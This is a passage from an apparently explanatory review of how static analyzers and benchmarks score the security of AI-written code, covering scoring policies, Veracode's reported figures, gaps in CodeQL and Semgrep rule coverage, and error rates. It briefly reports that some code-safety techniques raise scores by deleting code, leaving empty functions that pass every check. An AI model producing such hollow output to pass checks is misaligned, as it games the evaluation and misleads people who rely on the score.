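Model B appears much safer than Model A but isn't. Correcting its score with the recall measured on Model A gives about 21% insecure (15% divided by 0.725), which is still only about half the true figure. To know which recall to use, an evaluator would have to label a sample of each model's programs by hand, and do it again for each new model or prompt. The difference in recall also weakens the argument that analyzer scores are at least good for comparisons. For example, Model A could be last year's model and Model B its successor, trained on newer code that no longer uses the outdated functions.

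### Which flags count

An evaluator has to decide whether to count a program as insecure for any flag or only for a flag on the weakness that the task was meant to provoke. Pearce and colleagues counted only the target weakness, while CyberSecEval counts a match with any of its rules. Counting only the target excludes irrelevant flags, such as the warning about accepting connections from any address, which BaxBench's tasks make unavoidable. Because each task then tests one weakness, an evaluator can also compare a model's record on SQL injection with its record on weak cryptography. But the score leaves out the program's other flaws, which also matter to anyone who means to use it.

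The number of tools matters as much. Dai and colleagues counted a program as secure only if none of their three analyzers flagged it, whereas Bruni and colleagues counted a program as vulnerable only if two analyzers agreed. Under Dai's stricter rule, adding analyzers catches more insecure programs but also adds each tool's false positives. Requiring agreement removes many false positives, but an insecure program then passes if any one of the tools misses it.

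The two policies can give very different scores for the same code. If a program counted as vulnerable only when all three tools flagged it, GPT-4o's score on the BigCodeBench tasks would be at least 99.0%, the figure from CodeQL alone. If one flag were enough, the score would be at most 64.0%, the figure from Bearer alone. When a paper reports only that it used "three static analyzers", readers can't tell which policy it applied.

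### Whether the code has to work

An empty function has no vulnerabilities. Dai and colleagues give an example in which a technique meant to make a model's code safer left only the import lines and the function's header. The result would pass every security check. Peng and colleagues also object that earlier benchmarks let a model avoid all risk by writing code that does nothing. A later section covers techniques that raise scores by deleting code.

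CyberSecEval's designers anticipated the problem, so they reported BLEU next to the pass rate. *Give LLMs a Security Course* uses CodeBLEU, a variant for code, on the same tasks. Similarity to the reference code is a poor substitute for running the program, because a correct answer can look quite different from the reference and a broken one can differ from it by a single character. There is little alternative on these tasks because, as Dai and colleagues note, CyberSecEval's reference code consists of fragments, which makes it hard to write tests of whether an answer works.

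Where tests exist, evaluators can combine the two requirements. Dai and colleagues use "Secure@1" for the share of answers that an analyzer leaves unflagged and "Pass@1" for the share that pass all their tests. Secure-Pass@1, which they took from earlier work, is the share that do both. They consider it too strict, because a programmer may still find code useful if it fails one test and needs a small repair. Their alternative, SAFE, gives partial credit:

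SAFE@*k* = (1/*k*) × Σ *s* × (e^*p* − 1) / (e − 1)

The sum runs over a model's top *k* answers to a task. For each answer, *s* is 1 if no analyzer flags it and 0 otherwise, *p* is the share of tests it passes, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. An unflagged answer that passes every test scores 1. One that passes 80% of its tests scores 0.71, and one that passes half scores 0.38, so the formula gives less than proportional credit to code that works only partly. An empty function that passes no tests scores 0, as does any flagged answer, however well it works and however minor the flag.

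Here are the results for the same set of GPT-4o answers to BigCodeBench:

| What counts | Score |
|---|---|
| CodeQL raises no flag | 99.0% |
| Bandit raises no flag | 74.8% |
| Bearer raises no flag | 64.0% |
| The answer passes all tests | 60.4% |
| SAFE@1, with all three analyzers | 47.9% |
| The answer passes all tests and no analyzer flags it (Secure-Pass@1) | 37.7% |

A headline could report any of these figures as the share of GPT-4o's code that is good. Much of the code outside the 37.7% doesn't work, but readers could easily take the figure to mean that the other 62.3% is insecure. Among the answers that passed all tests, 62% had no flags from any of the three analyzers.

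On another set of Python tasks, SecCodePLT+, GPT-4o had a CodeQL score of 99.5% and a Secure-Pass@1 of 4.0%. Only 8.7% of its answers passed all tests. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the tasks. The tests may also be partly responsible, since a language model wrote their inputs and the expected results came from running one reference solution. An answer that interpreted a vague instruction in a different but reasonable way would fail.

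The *k* in these names has different meanings. SAFE@*k* is an average over *k* answers. Peng and colleagues' func-sec@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* answers is both functional and secure. For a task with *n* answers, of which *c* meet both conditions, it is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. The fraction is the chance that all *k* chosen answers fail, and the benchmark averages the result over its tasks. If 3 of 10 answers meet both conditions, the score is 30% for *k* = 1 and 92% for *k* = 5, although the answers are the same. On Peng and colleagues' benchmark, which uses security tests instead of an analyzer, GPT-4o scored 50.2% for one answer and 70.7% for 50. The larger figure helps only a programmer who can tell which of the 50 answers is the secure one. For someone who accepts the first suggestion,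 *k* = 1 is the relevant score.

### The Veracode scores

The current figures that journalists and companies quote most often come from Veracode, which sells tools for finding and fixing security flaws. For its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), Veracode tested 11 new models on 80 tasks. In each task, a model completes a function from a comment and Veracode's own static analyzer judges the result, according to the *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026). There are five tasks for each combination of four languages (C#, Java, JavaScript and Python) and four weaknesses: SQL injection, weak cryptography, cross-site scripting and log injection, in which an attacker can insert false entries into a program's records.

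Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (July 2026) reported an average security pass rate of 56%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest at 68%, and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-max scored lowest at 50%. Nearly all the code was syntactically valid, so answers that the analyzer couldn't parse did little to raise the scores. The prompts never mentioned security, and Veracode tested the models without the tools and reviews that software teams use. In those teams, models increasingly run and revise their own code.

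In an update on October 29, Veracode (2026) reported that the average had risen to 62% and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol shared the lead with 73%. It called this a record, above a previous high of 68%. But in November 2025 Veracode (2025) had announced a score of 72% for GPT-5 Mini, also on 80 tasks. The difference between 72% and 73% is about one task, and the difference between 68% and 73% is four. If we treat the 80 tasks as a random sample of similar ones, the margin of error on a score near 70% is about ten points either way.

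The results differ sharply by weakness, which the averages hide. Vonk (2026) compares them in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, a post on a personal technology blog.

| Weakness | Pass rate, July 2026 | Pass rate, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 12.6% |

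With the same models and analyzer, a benchmark with only the top two weaknesses would have given an average of about 85% in both months, and one with only the bottom two about 15%. The claim that "nearly half of AI-written code is insecure" therefore results largely from including two weaknesses that, according to this analyzer, models usually avoid and two that they usually don't.

Vonk also noticed that the October breakdowns do not match the reported overall score of 62%. The four figures by weakness average 50.4% and the results by language average 52.9%, though the 18 individual model scores average 62.1%. Vonk suggests that the weaknesses may have had different weights or numbers of tasks, but this is unlikely if Veracode kept its design of five tasks per combination, which weights each weakness equally. The breakdowns may instead come from a different group of models. The July release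 has a similar discrepancy, with large, medium and small models averaging 53%, 51% and 51%, compared with 56% overall.

The source of the six-point gain is also unclear. The average score across the four weaknesses rose by only about one point between July and October. As Vonk points out, part of the gain may come from the choice of models, since Veracode tested 11 in July and 18 in October. A test of whether models are improving would compare each model with its predecessor from the same company on the same tasks, with enough repeated runs to rule out chance.

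We also can't correct the 62% with the formulas above unless we know the analyzer's precision and recall on these models' answers. The low scores for log injection might reflect a real weakness of the models, a rule that flags any outside text written to a log, or both. Because the pass rate is only 12%, people who don't work for Veracode could find out by labeling a fairly small sample of the flagged functions.

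Veracode's commercial interest affects which comparisons it publishes, though it doesn't make its numbers wrong. The July release ends by recommending several of its products. According to Vonk, the October post concludes that a mid-range model combined with Veracode's scanner is a better choice than a top model whose code goes unchecked. If the same scanner also grades the code, the combination will almost certainly score higher, because fixing whatever the scanner flags raises the score whether or not the flagged code was dangerous.

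## Which weaknesses the rules cover

Veracode's scores cover four weaknesses in four languages. General-purpose analyzers have rules for many more, but they can still report nothing on an insecure program because no rule matches its flaw. The analyzer may have no rule for that type of weakness, or it may have one for C# but not Python, or for one database library but not another. It may also have a rule for the right weakness and library that recognizes only some forms of the mistake. The tools' makers publish lists of their rules, so evaluators can check for missing rules before scanning, but they have to test an existing rule to find which forms of the mistake it misses.

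### What the published counts mean

GitHub's release notes list how many security queries CodeQL runs and how many CWEs those queries cover. The figures below come from *CodeQL 2.21.3* (2025), *CodeQL 2.23.7* (2025) and *CodeQL 2.26.1* (2026).

| Date of release | Default suite | Added by the extended suite |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 452 queries, 168 CWEs | 136 queries, 35 CWEs |
| December 2025 | 491 queries, 166 CWEs | 135 queries, 35 CWEs |
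| July 2026 | 497 queries, 170 CWEs | 131 queries, 32 CWEs |

In 14 months CodeQL's default suite gained 45 queries but covered only two more CWEs. With the extended suite included, the number of CWEs covered fell from 203 to 202. Most of the new queries evidently deal with weaknesses that CodeQL already covered in some other form or language.

These totals combine all of CodeQL's languages, so they are of little use for judging a benchmark in one language. GitHub also publishes a list for each language, but a CWE may be listed just because a query covers a narrower one. GitHub's *CodeQL CWE coverage* explains that each security query carries the most precise CWEs that apply, and that the CWE system arranges weaknesses as parents and children. In GitHub's *CWE coverage for Python*, the SQL injection query therefore appears under CWE-89 and three broader CWEs. The Python list also includes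 queries about code quality, such as one for unused variables, and it doesn't show which suite runs a query.

A CWE is sometimes on a list because of a query that few readers would expect. CWE-862 is missing authorization, where a program never checks whether a user may do something, but one of the queries under that number in GitHub's list for C# detects empty passwords in configuration files.

### Gaps between languages and libraries

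CodeQL gained Go queries in December 2025 for weak encryption algorithms, weak hashing of sensitive data, and cookies that browsers may send over an unencrypted connection, according to GitHub's changelog entry on CodeQL 2.23.7 and 2.23.8. An evaluator who compared a model's Go and Python programs shortly before that could have concluded that the model was better at cryptography in Go, when CodeQL just had fewer cryptography rules for Go. A model's score can also fall when someone rescans the same programs with a newer release that has more rules.

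Semgrep supports more than 30 languages, but someone still has to write the rules for them. Its public registry contains community rules, third-party rules, and proprietary Pro rules. According to Semgrep, the free Community Edition comes with the registry's openly licensed rules. Semgrep, which sells the Pro rules, says they improve coverage of languages and vulnerability types, so two studies that report using Semgrep may have had different coverage.

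Many rules apply to a single library. In 2023, Semgrep illustrated the difference between community and Pro rules with a community rule for SQL injection in Go programs that use pgx, a PostgreSQL library. Code that uses a different library needs a different rule, so a model's code will look safer if it uses a library that no rule covers.

An analyzer can have a rule for every type of weakness in a sample and still miss most of them. In a master's thesis, *A Hybrid Multi-Agent Architecture for Enhancing CodeQL Static Analysis*, De Rosa (2026) ran CodeQL's standard queries on 26 Python files from real projects, each with a publicly recorded vulnerability of a type that CodeQL covers. CodeQL reported the right weakness in 1 of 10 files with SQL injection, 2 of 7 with command injection, and none of the 9 with cross-site scripting. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 named the right weakness in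 20 of the 26 files. De Rosa then used the model to work out which sources and sinks CodeQL's queries lacked.

Missing library descriptions are a plausible explanation, but that diagnosis came from the model. The files also came without the rest of their projects, so in some cases the untrusted data may have entered through code that CodeQL did not have. The agent's success is less impressive than it looks because it made 84 reports about 26 files, which gave it about three chances per file to name the right weakness.

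### Weaknesses without a local pattern

GitHub's Python list, as of August 2026, has gaps that follow a pattern:

| Weakness | CodeQL's Python queries |
|---|---|
| Missing authentication for a critical function (CWE-306) | None |
| Session fixation (CWE-384) | None |
| Unrestricted file upload (CWE-434) | None |
| Insufficiently protected credentials (CWE-522) | One, about logins through LDAP, a directory service |
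| Sessions that last too long (CWE-613) | None |
| Access to other users' records by ID (CWE-639) | None |
| Use of resources without limits (CWE-770) | One, about Unicode characters |
| Missing authorization (CWE-862) | None |
| Incorrect authorization (CWE-863) | None |

The following function, which lets users of an accounting website delete an invoice, shows why such weaknesses resist rules.

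```python
@app.route("/invoices/<int:number>/delete", methods=["POST"])
@login_required
def delete_invoice(number):
    invoice = Invoice.query.get_or_404(number)
    db.session.delete(invoice)
    db.session.commit()
    return redirect("/invoices")
```

Only logged-in visitors can run the function, and it contains nothing like the joined strings in `find_order`. But it never checks whose invoice it is deleting, so any user can delete another customer's invoice by changing the number in the web address. The same lines would be correct in a small office where every employee may delete any invoice, and nothing in the code shows which kind of site it belongs to.

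A rule could search for functions that delete a record without checking who owns it. The rule's author would have to know which records have owners and what forms the check can take. The check might be an `if` statement, a condition in the database query, or a setting for the whole site. weggli's rule about NULL pointers also searches for a missing check, but a comparison with NULL looks much the same in every C program, while permission checks vary from one application to the next.

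CodeQL does have rules of this kind for C#. GitHub's *Insecure Direct Object Reference* describes one for functions that accept a record's ID without checking the current user's rights, the fault in `delete_invoice`. GitHub's *Missing function level access control* describes another, for sensitive actions with no authorization check. These rules are feasible because many C# websites use Microsoft's ASP.NET framework, which has standard ways to express permissions. According to GitHub's *Module MissingFunctionLevelAccessControlQuery*, CodeQL can recognize authorization in an attribute attached to a function or in the function's code, and has components for reading a site's configuration file.

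The rules work poorly when a project has its own permission system. One C# developer reported dozens of apparent false positives from the two rules, and a maintainer replied on GitHub that it was hard to see how general rules could recognize the custom system. GitHub rates the precision of both rules as medium and runs them only in its larger suites, so an evaluator who keeps the default suite won't use them even on C#.

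Faults in session handling are often missing steps too. For example, a website should give a visitor a new session identifier at login, because an attacker may have planted the old one. If the scanned code doesn't do this, the framework may do it automatically, or the step may be in a file that the evaluator didn't scan. How long a session should last depends on the type of site, such as a bank or a newspaper. CodeQL's Python queries do cover cookies with unsafe settings, because those settings appear in the code.

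The same is true of resource exhaustion. The Python list includes queries for regular expressions that can take an extremely long time to run and for compressed files that expand to an enormous size. Both involve something a rule can recognize, but a missing limit on login attempts does not, and the site's operator may have set the limit on the web server instead.

Errors in business logic are the hardest for rules to cover. If a shop's program accepts an order for minus three shirts and pays the customer, it has still multiplied two valid numbers, the price and the quantity, correctly. Recognizing the mistake requires knowing that a customer can't order a negative number of shirts.

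An evaluator who counts clean programs as secure gives every model full marks on all weaknesses that have no rule.

### Giving the rest to a language model

Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) encountered these gaps in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, which compares seven AI tools, including GPT-4o, Claude 3, Gemini and IBM's watsonx. They gave each tool 81 Python tasks based on Pearce and colleagues' scenarios and searched all 567 answers for 12 weaknesses. CodeQL found no instances of six of the weaknesses, and it had no query for three of those six. Judging by GitHub's list, the three were missing authentication, unrestricted file upload and insufficiently protected credentials. The researchers used GPT-4o to look for all six instead.

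GPT-4o supplied 436 of the study's 995 findings, and 356 of these concerned the three weaknesses that apparently had no CodeQL query. CodeQL alone would have missed the study's second and third most common weaknesses: insufficiently protected credentials (210 findings) and unrestricted upload (130).

These numbers depend on GPT-4o's judgment, and the study did not measure how accurate that was. GPT-4o also graded its own code as well as other models' code. It reported 51 cases of SQL injection, while CodeQL, which has a query for that weakness, found none. Some of the 51 may be mistakes, since the discussion of them mentions programs that pass values as parameters, which is the standard fix.

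Rule coverage also affected the ranking of the seven AI tools. The most common weakness was exposure of sensitive information, with 381 findings. Of these, 69% came from web applications that run in Flask's debug mode, which can let visitors run code on the server. A rule can detect this from one setting. In total, watsonx had the second-fewest findings, 120, and Claude 3 had the most, 173. Excluding exposure of sensitive information, watsonx had the most, 103, and Claude 3 was in the middle of the group with 89.

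### Three scanners on the same code

BigCodeBench's tasks were not designed around particular weaknesses, so the score an analyzer gives to answers depends heavily on which rules it has. Dai and colleagues looked closely at one set of answers, written by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model after training with SafeCoder, a method that uses examples of code with and without vulnerabilities. The last column below is calculated from the scores and the number of tasks, 1,140.

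| Analyzer | Security score | Programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 98.8% | 14 |
| Bandit | 74.8% | 287 |
| Bearer | 65.4% | 395 |

CodeQL's flags covered only four types of weakness. Bandit covered slightly more types than Bearer, but it didn't report weak hashes (CWE-328) or password hashes that are too quick to compute (CWE-916), though at least one of the other two tools reported each. Much of Bearer's low score comes from the 200 reports of weak cryptography (CWE-327) mentioned earlier. If each report concerned a different program with no other flags, Bearer's score without this weakness would be 82.9%, well above Bandit's.

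Whether a weak algorithm is a security problem depends on what it is used for. MD5, an old hash function, is unsafe for storing passwords but adequate for finding accidental duplicates among photographs. A rule that flags every use of MD5 would flag both. One of CodeQL's Python queries for CWE-327 flags weak hashing only when the data is sensitive. If a task asks for MD5, the flag results from the task's wording rather than the model's choice. The 200 reports could therefore include many real weaknesses that CodeQL missed, many harmless uses, or both.

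Dai and colleagues' manual check of another set of programs suggests that the strictest tool, which gives the lowest score, is not necessarily the most accurate. They sampled answers to SecCodePLT+ from a Mistral model trained with SVEN, a method similar to SafeCoder. Of the 42 programs in the results, they judged 21 insecure and 21 secure, so the true security score was 50%. They also tested two language models as judges.

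| Judge | Insecure programs flagged | Secure programs flagged | Correct verdicts | Security score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 | 23 | 95% |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 | 22 | 88% |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 | 24 | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 | 18 | 23 | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21 | 21 | 21 | 0% |

The scores range from 0% to 95%, but each judge assessed only 21 to 24 of the 42 programs correctly, and random guessing would average 21. Bearer's score is closest to the truth partly because its six false positives offset half of its 12 misses. The sample is small, but it shows that a score can be nearly right even when many of the verdicts behind it are wrong. The two language models are older and weaker than those of late 2026, but their results are a reason for caution about GPT-4o's findings in Morkonda and colleagues' study.

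Whether a security method appears to work can also depend on the analyzer. When Dai and colleagues applied PromSec to GPT-4o on BigCodeBench, Bearer's score rose from 64.0% to 68.6%, Bandit's fell from 74.8% to 74.5%, and CodeQL's stayed at 99.0%.

### Rules written for the benchmark's own tasks

Evaluators can fill some gaps by writing rules for their own tasks. In *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ways of making a model's code safer by changing a small part of the model. They judged the results on 53 unfinished programs with 41 CodeQL rules, of which 29 were official and 12 were scenario-specific rules from earlier benchmarks.

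A rule written for one task can be much more exact than a general one. Many of the unfinished programs in this study already contain the imports, variables and function headers, so the rule writer knows which value is untrusted and which call could do harm. For `delete_invoice`, the rule could require a call to a particular function that checks ownership. The original benchmark's creators inspected its rules by hand, and Sun and colleagues mostly agreed with CodeQL in a small check of the outputs.

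If evaluators add rules written for specific tasks, the score applies only to those tasks. If a model checks ownership in the database query instead of calling the function the rule expects, the rule will flag a secure program. Models that write in unfamiliar styles are more likely to be wrongly flagged, so the rules may need revision for each new generation of models. The score also isn't directly comparable with one from the official rules alone.

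In Sun and colleagues' results, scores depended on the choice of tasks. Before any changes, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B averaged 78.8% on tasks for nine weaknesses and 58.6% on tasks for 17 others, while Llama 3.1 8B averaged 67.7% and 53.6%. Even within the first group, scores varied so much from task to task that the 95% confidence interval for one Llama result, 68.6%, runs from 44.0% to 93.2%. Sun and colleagues describe their score as a proxy based on static analysis, not a guarantee of security.

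### What pooling adds

Another remedy is to pool several analyzers and count a program as insecure if any of them flags it, as Dai and colleagues did. Sun and colleagues did the same in an additional test on CodeGuard+, a benchmark that has 91 tasks for 34 CWEs and combines CodeQL with SonarQube. Pooling helps most when the tools' rules cover different weaknesses, as with the weak hashes that Bandit didn't report.

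The manual check of 42 programs gives a rough idea of the gain from pooling the tools. CodeQL, Bandit and Bearer caught 2, 3 and 9 of the 21 insecure programs, respectively. Together they caught at most 14, assuming no overlap, so at least seven insecure programs would still have counted as secure. The pooled tools would also have wrongly flagged six to eight of the 21 secure programs.

Under this policy, each added tool can only lower a model's score or leave it unchanged, so scores from different numbers of tools aren't comparable. If none of the tools has a rule for missing ownership checks, `delete_invoice` will be reported as clean no matter how many an evaluator runs.

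## Why an existing rule still misses or misfires

An analyzer can also misjudge a weakness it has a rule for. Peng and colleagues give the example of a CodeQL rule that looks for incomplete checks of web addresses. SecurityEval, an earlier benchmark, uses the rule to judge a task in which a program redirects visitors to an address they supply. The rule flags two insecure versions of such a check but misses two others that are only slightly different. It also flags a secure version.

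The check is supposed to let visitors reach only trusted sites. The rule looks for text operations that programmers often misuse in such checks, including Python's `in`, `startswith` and `endswith`, rather than testing whether the check works. These operations are reasonable warning signs, because finding a trusted name somewhere in an address doesn't establish where the address leads. But the rule can miss the same mistake made with an unlisted operation, and it can flag a secure program that uses a listed one correctly. To get all five versions right, CodeQL would have to determine which addresses each check accepts.

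Peng and colleagues chose these versions to show that such errors happen, so the example can't be used to estimate how common they are. But it shows that a rule can fail even on a few lines of self-contained code.

### Why rules miss flaws

Many misses occur because a rule doesn't cover the functions a project uses. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with memory leaks, in which a program reserves memory and never releases it. Large C projects often have their own functions for both steps. In one example, a function reserves memory with `nlmsg_new` and then returns early without releasing it. A rule that covers only standard functions such as `malloc` doesn't detect that the program reserved any memory.

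With its default settings, CodeQL found 3 of 50 known leaks. When researchers supplied the names of each project's own functions and changed nothing else, it found 28. An SQL injection rule can miss an unfamiliar sink in the same way.

CodeQL still missed 22 memory leaks. Li and colleagues explain that its built-in queries mostly track memory held in a function's local variables. If the program stores the memory's address in a larger structure, the queries report no leak, on the assumption that other code will release the memory. That assumption is often correct, but the queries miss leaks when no other code releases it.

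A rule can also miss a flaw because it treats an inadequate check as a sanitizer. The analyzer stops following the data at that check, so it doesn't report the flaw.

An analyzer may also fail to follow a value from one function to another. Nagios, a system-monitoring program, had a flaw in which one function could pass a NULL pointer to several others that used it without checking. In *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026) copied three of the receiving functions into a small test program and ran a CodeQL query for missing NULL checks. The query flagged a simple example where the NULL stayed within one function, but it missed all three Nagios functions. CodeQL's library treats pointers as valid by default and looks for NULL values only within each function, so it did not connect the caller's NULL to the functions that received it. The standard security suites did not include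 this query, and adding it would not have caught the flaw in these functions.

Other flaws depend on exact values. The web cache Varnish had one in its code for reading line endings, and the fix makes the program advance by exactly the length of the ending it just read. Semgrep scanned the right file, apparently without trouble, and reported nothing before or after the fix. The rules that Tang and colleagues inspected mostly match calls to risky functions, but this mistake was in the arithmetic. Tang and colleagues don't rule out that some other rule could describe it.

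Finally, an analyzer can finish normally without having analyzed all the code. Every Semgrep run in Tang and colleagues' experiments reported success, but in 79% of the cases they scored, Semgrep also reported that it could not parse part of the code or that a rule had timed out. In another 109 cases, it scanned no files.

### Why rules flag harmless code

Many false positives come from code that would be dangerous elsewhere but is harmless in its context. Li and colleagues ran CodeQL on gpac, a multimedia program, and got 6,345 warnings about pointers that might be NULL. They attribute 4,827 of these to functions that, by the project's conventions, never return NULL. Programmers therefore leave out the NULL check, and the rule flags each omission.

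A tool can also misinterpret code, for example by treating C as C++. In C++, `delete` releases memory, but in C it is an ordinary name, and a C function in the XML library libxml2 uses it as a variable name. A Semgrep rule meant for C++ reported eight times that this function used memory after releasing it. Each time, the supposed release was the line `delete = cur;`, which only stores a value.

Li and colleagues sorted the false positives from 24 open-source C, C++ and Java projects and modules to see which causes are most common. The table gives the results for two of the analyzers.

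| Main cause of the false positive | CodeQL | Semgrep |
|---|---|---|
| The tool didn't take account of relevant code in other functions or files | 35.8% | 27.0% |
| The tool treated a harmless operation as a risky one | 16.2% | 49.3% |
| Values or conditions make the reported path impossible | 20.2% | 0% |
| The program's structure makes the reported path impossible | 15.6% | 4.9% |
| The tool overlooked a check, sanitizer, initialization or release | 9.4% | 16.5% |
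| Other | 2.8% | 2.3% |

Semgrep's most common error was misjudging a single operation, while most of CodeQL's errors concerned how data or control moves through the program. This fits how the two tools work.

The exact shares are less certain. OpenAI's Codex agent did most of the sorting, and a manual check of 425 of its labels, covering all the tools, found 88% correct. Each false positive received only one cause, and an overlooked sanitizer was counted as that cause only if the tool had identified the risky operations and the path correctly. Overlooked sanitizers may therefore contribute to more false positives than the table shows. Almost nine in ten of CodeQL's false positives also came from three C programs, including gpac.

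### Error rates on known vulnerabilities

Publicly recorded vulnerabilities in human-written software provide a reference point for how much analyzers miss. Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner (2022), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers*, ran six tools on 27 programs with 192 known vulnerabilities. The best single tool, an unnamed commercial product, missed 47% of them when any flag in one affected function counted as a detection, and 80% when it had to flag every affected function and name the right class of weakness.

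The best combinations of tools still missed between 30% and 69% of the vulnerabilities, and they flagged 15 percentage points more of the programs' functions than single tools did. Under the most lenient definition, they flagged roughly 8,000 more functions and found 34 more vulnerabilities. Only 223 of the 55,203 functions had a known vulnerability, so most of the extra flags were probably false positives.

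The lenient figure may overstate what the tools can do, because it counts a flag for an unrelated problem in the same function as a success. But the tools date from 2018 to 2020, and newer versions may do better. The study's result for CodeQL is too low, because the tool failed to finish on a group of programs with 59 of the vulnerabilities, and the researchers counted all 59 as missed.

More recent results are no better. Li and colleagues tested newer tools on eight types of vulnerability and required them to report the vulnerable point itself. CodeQL found 15 of 110 vulnerabilities in C and C++ and 22 of 155 in Java. Semgrep found none of the 110 in C and C++. It had relevant rules for 105 of the Java vulnerabilities and found 7 of those.

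Coding agents found many more vulnerabilities than the analyzers did. Codex, running GPT-5.4, found 66 of those in C and C++ and 99 of those in Java. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 65 and 127, respectively. The vulnerabilities were already public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. Still, the results suggest that many of the flaws were detectable from the source code and that the analyzers missed them because of their rules.

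### Telling vulnerable code from fixed code

Tang and colleagues tested how often the tools also flag code without the vulnerability, using 20,000 versions of C and C++ projects from 2016 to 2025. Half contained a known vulnerability, and in the other half developers had just fixed one. A version counted as judged "vulnerable" if the tool raised at least one relevant flag in a selected set of changed files.

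Distinguishing a vulnerable program from its fixed version is hard because a fix often changes only a few lines. That similarity also makes the test fair. If the secure programs came from different projects, a tool could score well just by flagging projects with an old-fashioned style. Evaluators of AI-written code face a similar problem, since two models' answers to the same task may differ only in whether they include a necessary check. If an analyzer flags both answers or neither, its results don't show which model's answer is safer.

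The table shows the results. The column for random flagging is calculated from the study's counts.

| Tool | Vulnerable versions flagged | Fixed versions flagged | F1 | F1 if the same number of flags were random | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 46.5% | 47.9% | 0.478 | 0.485 | 0.495 |
| CodeQL, 2021 release | 7.1% | 7.5% | 0.123 | 0.127 | 0.498 |
| CodeQL, 2024 release | 13.1% | 13.0% | 0.208 | 0.207 | 0.501 |
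| CodeQL, 2026 release | 20.7% | 21.3% | 0.292 | 0.296 | 0.497 |
| Infer, 2021 release | 3.6% | 3.7% | 0.066 | 0.068 | 0.499 |
| Infer, 2024 release | 10.2% | 5.1% | 0.177 | 0.133 | 0.526 |
| Infer, 2026 release | 8.5% | 8.9% | 0.145 | 0.148 | 0.498 |

F1 combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 combines precision and recall into a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if both are high. Semgrep had the best F1 in the study, about 0.48, with a precision of 49.2% and a recall of 46.5%. But half the versions were vulnerable, so a tool that flags at random would also have a precision of about 50%, and its F1 would depend only on how much it flags. Tossing a coin to decide whether to flag each version would give an F1 of 0.50, and flagging every version would give 0.67, both higher than Semgrep's.

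AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't have this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable version gets more flags than a randomly chosen fixed one, with ties counted as half. A perfect tool scores 1 and a random one scores 0.5. If a tool gives only a yes or no, AUROC equals (1 + *J*) / 2, where *J* is Youden's index, so a tool with an index of 0 has an AUROC of 0.5.

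Semgrep flagged so much largely because one rule matches any call to `memset`, a common C function that fills a block of memory. The rule produced 63% of the findings that counted. It flagged 3,837 vulnerable versions and 3,932 fixed ones.

CodeQL's F1 more than doubled between 2021 and 2026, but its verdicts became no more informative, because the later releases flagged more of both the vulnerable and the fixed versions, in almost equal measure. The 2024 release of Infer, an analyzer from Meta, was the only one to do noticeably better than chance. It flagged vulnerable versions twice as often as fixed ones, but still missed 90% of the vulnerable ones.

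Incomplete parsing doesn't explain Semgrep's result. In the 4,045 cases without any parsing or timeout message, it still flagged about as many of the fixed versions (32.4%) as the vulnerable ones (31.8%).

The study's choice of files is a more serious concern. For many vulnerable versions, the tools' verdicts covered the files that developers had changed just before that version, and the vulnerability was sometimes in a different file. Semgrep could not have found a vulnerability in a file it didn't scan. Tang and colleagues examined 20 groups of vulnerable and fixed versions from the Semgrep results, and in 11 of them the vulnerable versions shared no scored files with the fixed ones. They had picked these groups for their unusually large drops in F1, so the problem may be less common elsewhere, but the study doesn't establish how common it is.

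Under this scoring method, a flag was therefore almost no help in telling whether a version was vulnerable. The results don't show that the rules would fail if every scan covered the right file. A flag on a fixed version may also point to another real flaw, which the study would count as a false positive.

Some apparent successes were also accidental. For a 2023 vulnerability in the network program HAProxy, CodeQL's 2024 release flagged the same line before and after the fix, which dealt with an empty header and left that line unchanged. The scoring counted these warnings as one true positive and one false positive, though CodeQL had not detected the vulnerability.

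In the cases that Tang and colleagues examined closely, only 6 of 39 CodeQL findings and 2 of 620 Infer findings were on a line that the fix changed. Counting only those findings as correct is too strict because, as Lipp and colleagues point out, analyzers usually mark the place where a mistake does harm, which may be some lines away from the mistake.

### Whether these rates carry over to AI-written code

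The percentages above shouldn't be applied directly to AI-written code. They come from C, C++ and Java code, and many of the vulnerabilities are memory errors. Many benchmarks of AI-written code use Python, and ordinary Python code rarely has memory errors.

Analyzers may do better on benchmark answers because a short answer has fewer functions to follow data through. Models also tend to use popular libraries, which the rules are more likely to cover, and their answers tend to need fewer project-specific functions like `nlmsg_new`.

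Lipp and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Infer found 79% of the flaws in the Juliet Test Suite, a collection of small programs that experts wrote to contain known mistakes. But in their own tests on real software, Infer was among the weaker tools. Like the Juliet programs, benchmark tasks for language models are short and built around a single weakness.

But analyzers can do poorly even on short code. *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (Gnieciak and Szandala, 2025) used ten C# projects of no more than 5,500 characters each, with 63 planted flaws in total, such as SQL injection and passwords written into the code. SonarQube had an F1 of 0.26, CodeQL 0.39 and the commercial tool Snyk Code 0.55. The flaws included outdated dependencies, which rules about code don't necessarily cover, so the scores may partly reflect missing rules.

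Shortness can also remove information that a rule needs, as it did with CyberSecEval's excerpts.

The few direct measurements of recall on AI-written code range from 79% for Meta's detector to about 10% for CodeQL in Dai and colleagues' manual check.

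## Agreement with human security reviewers

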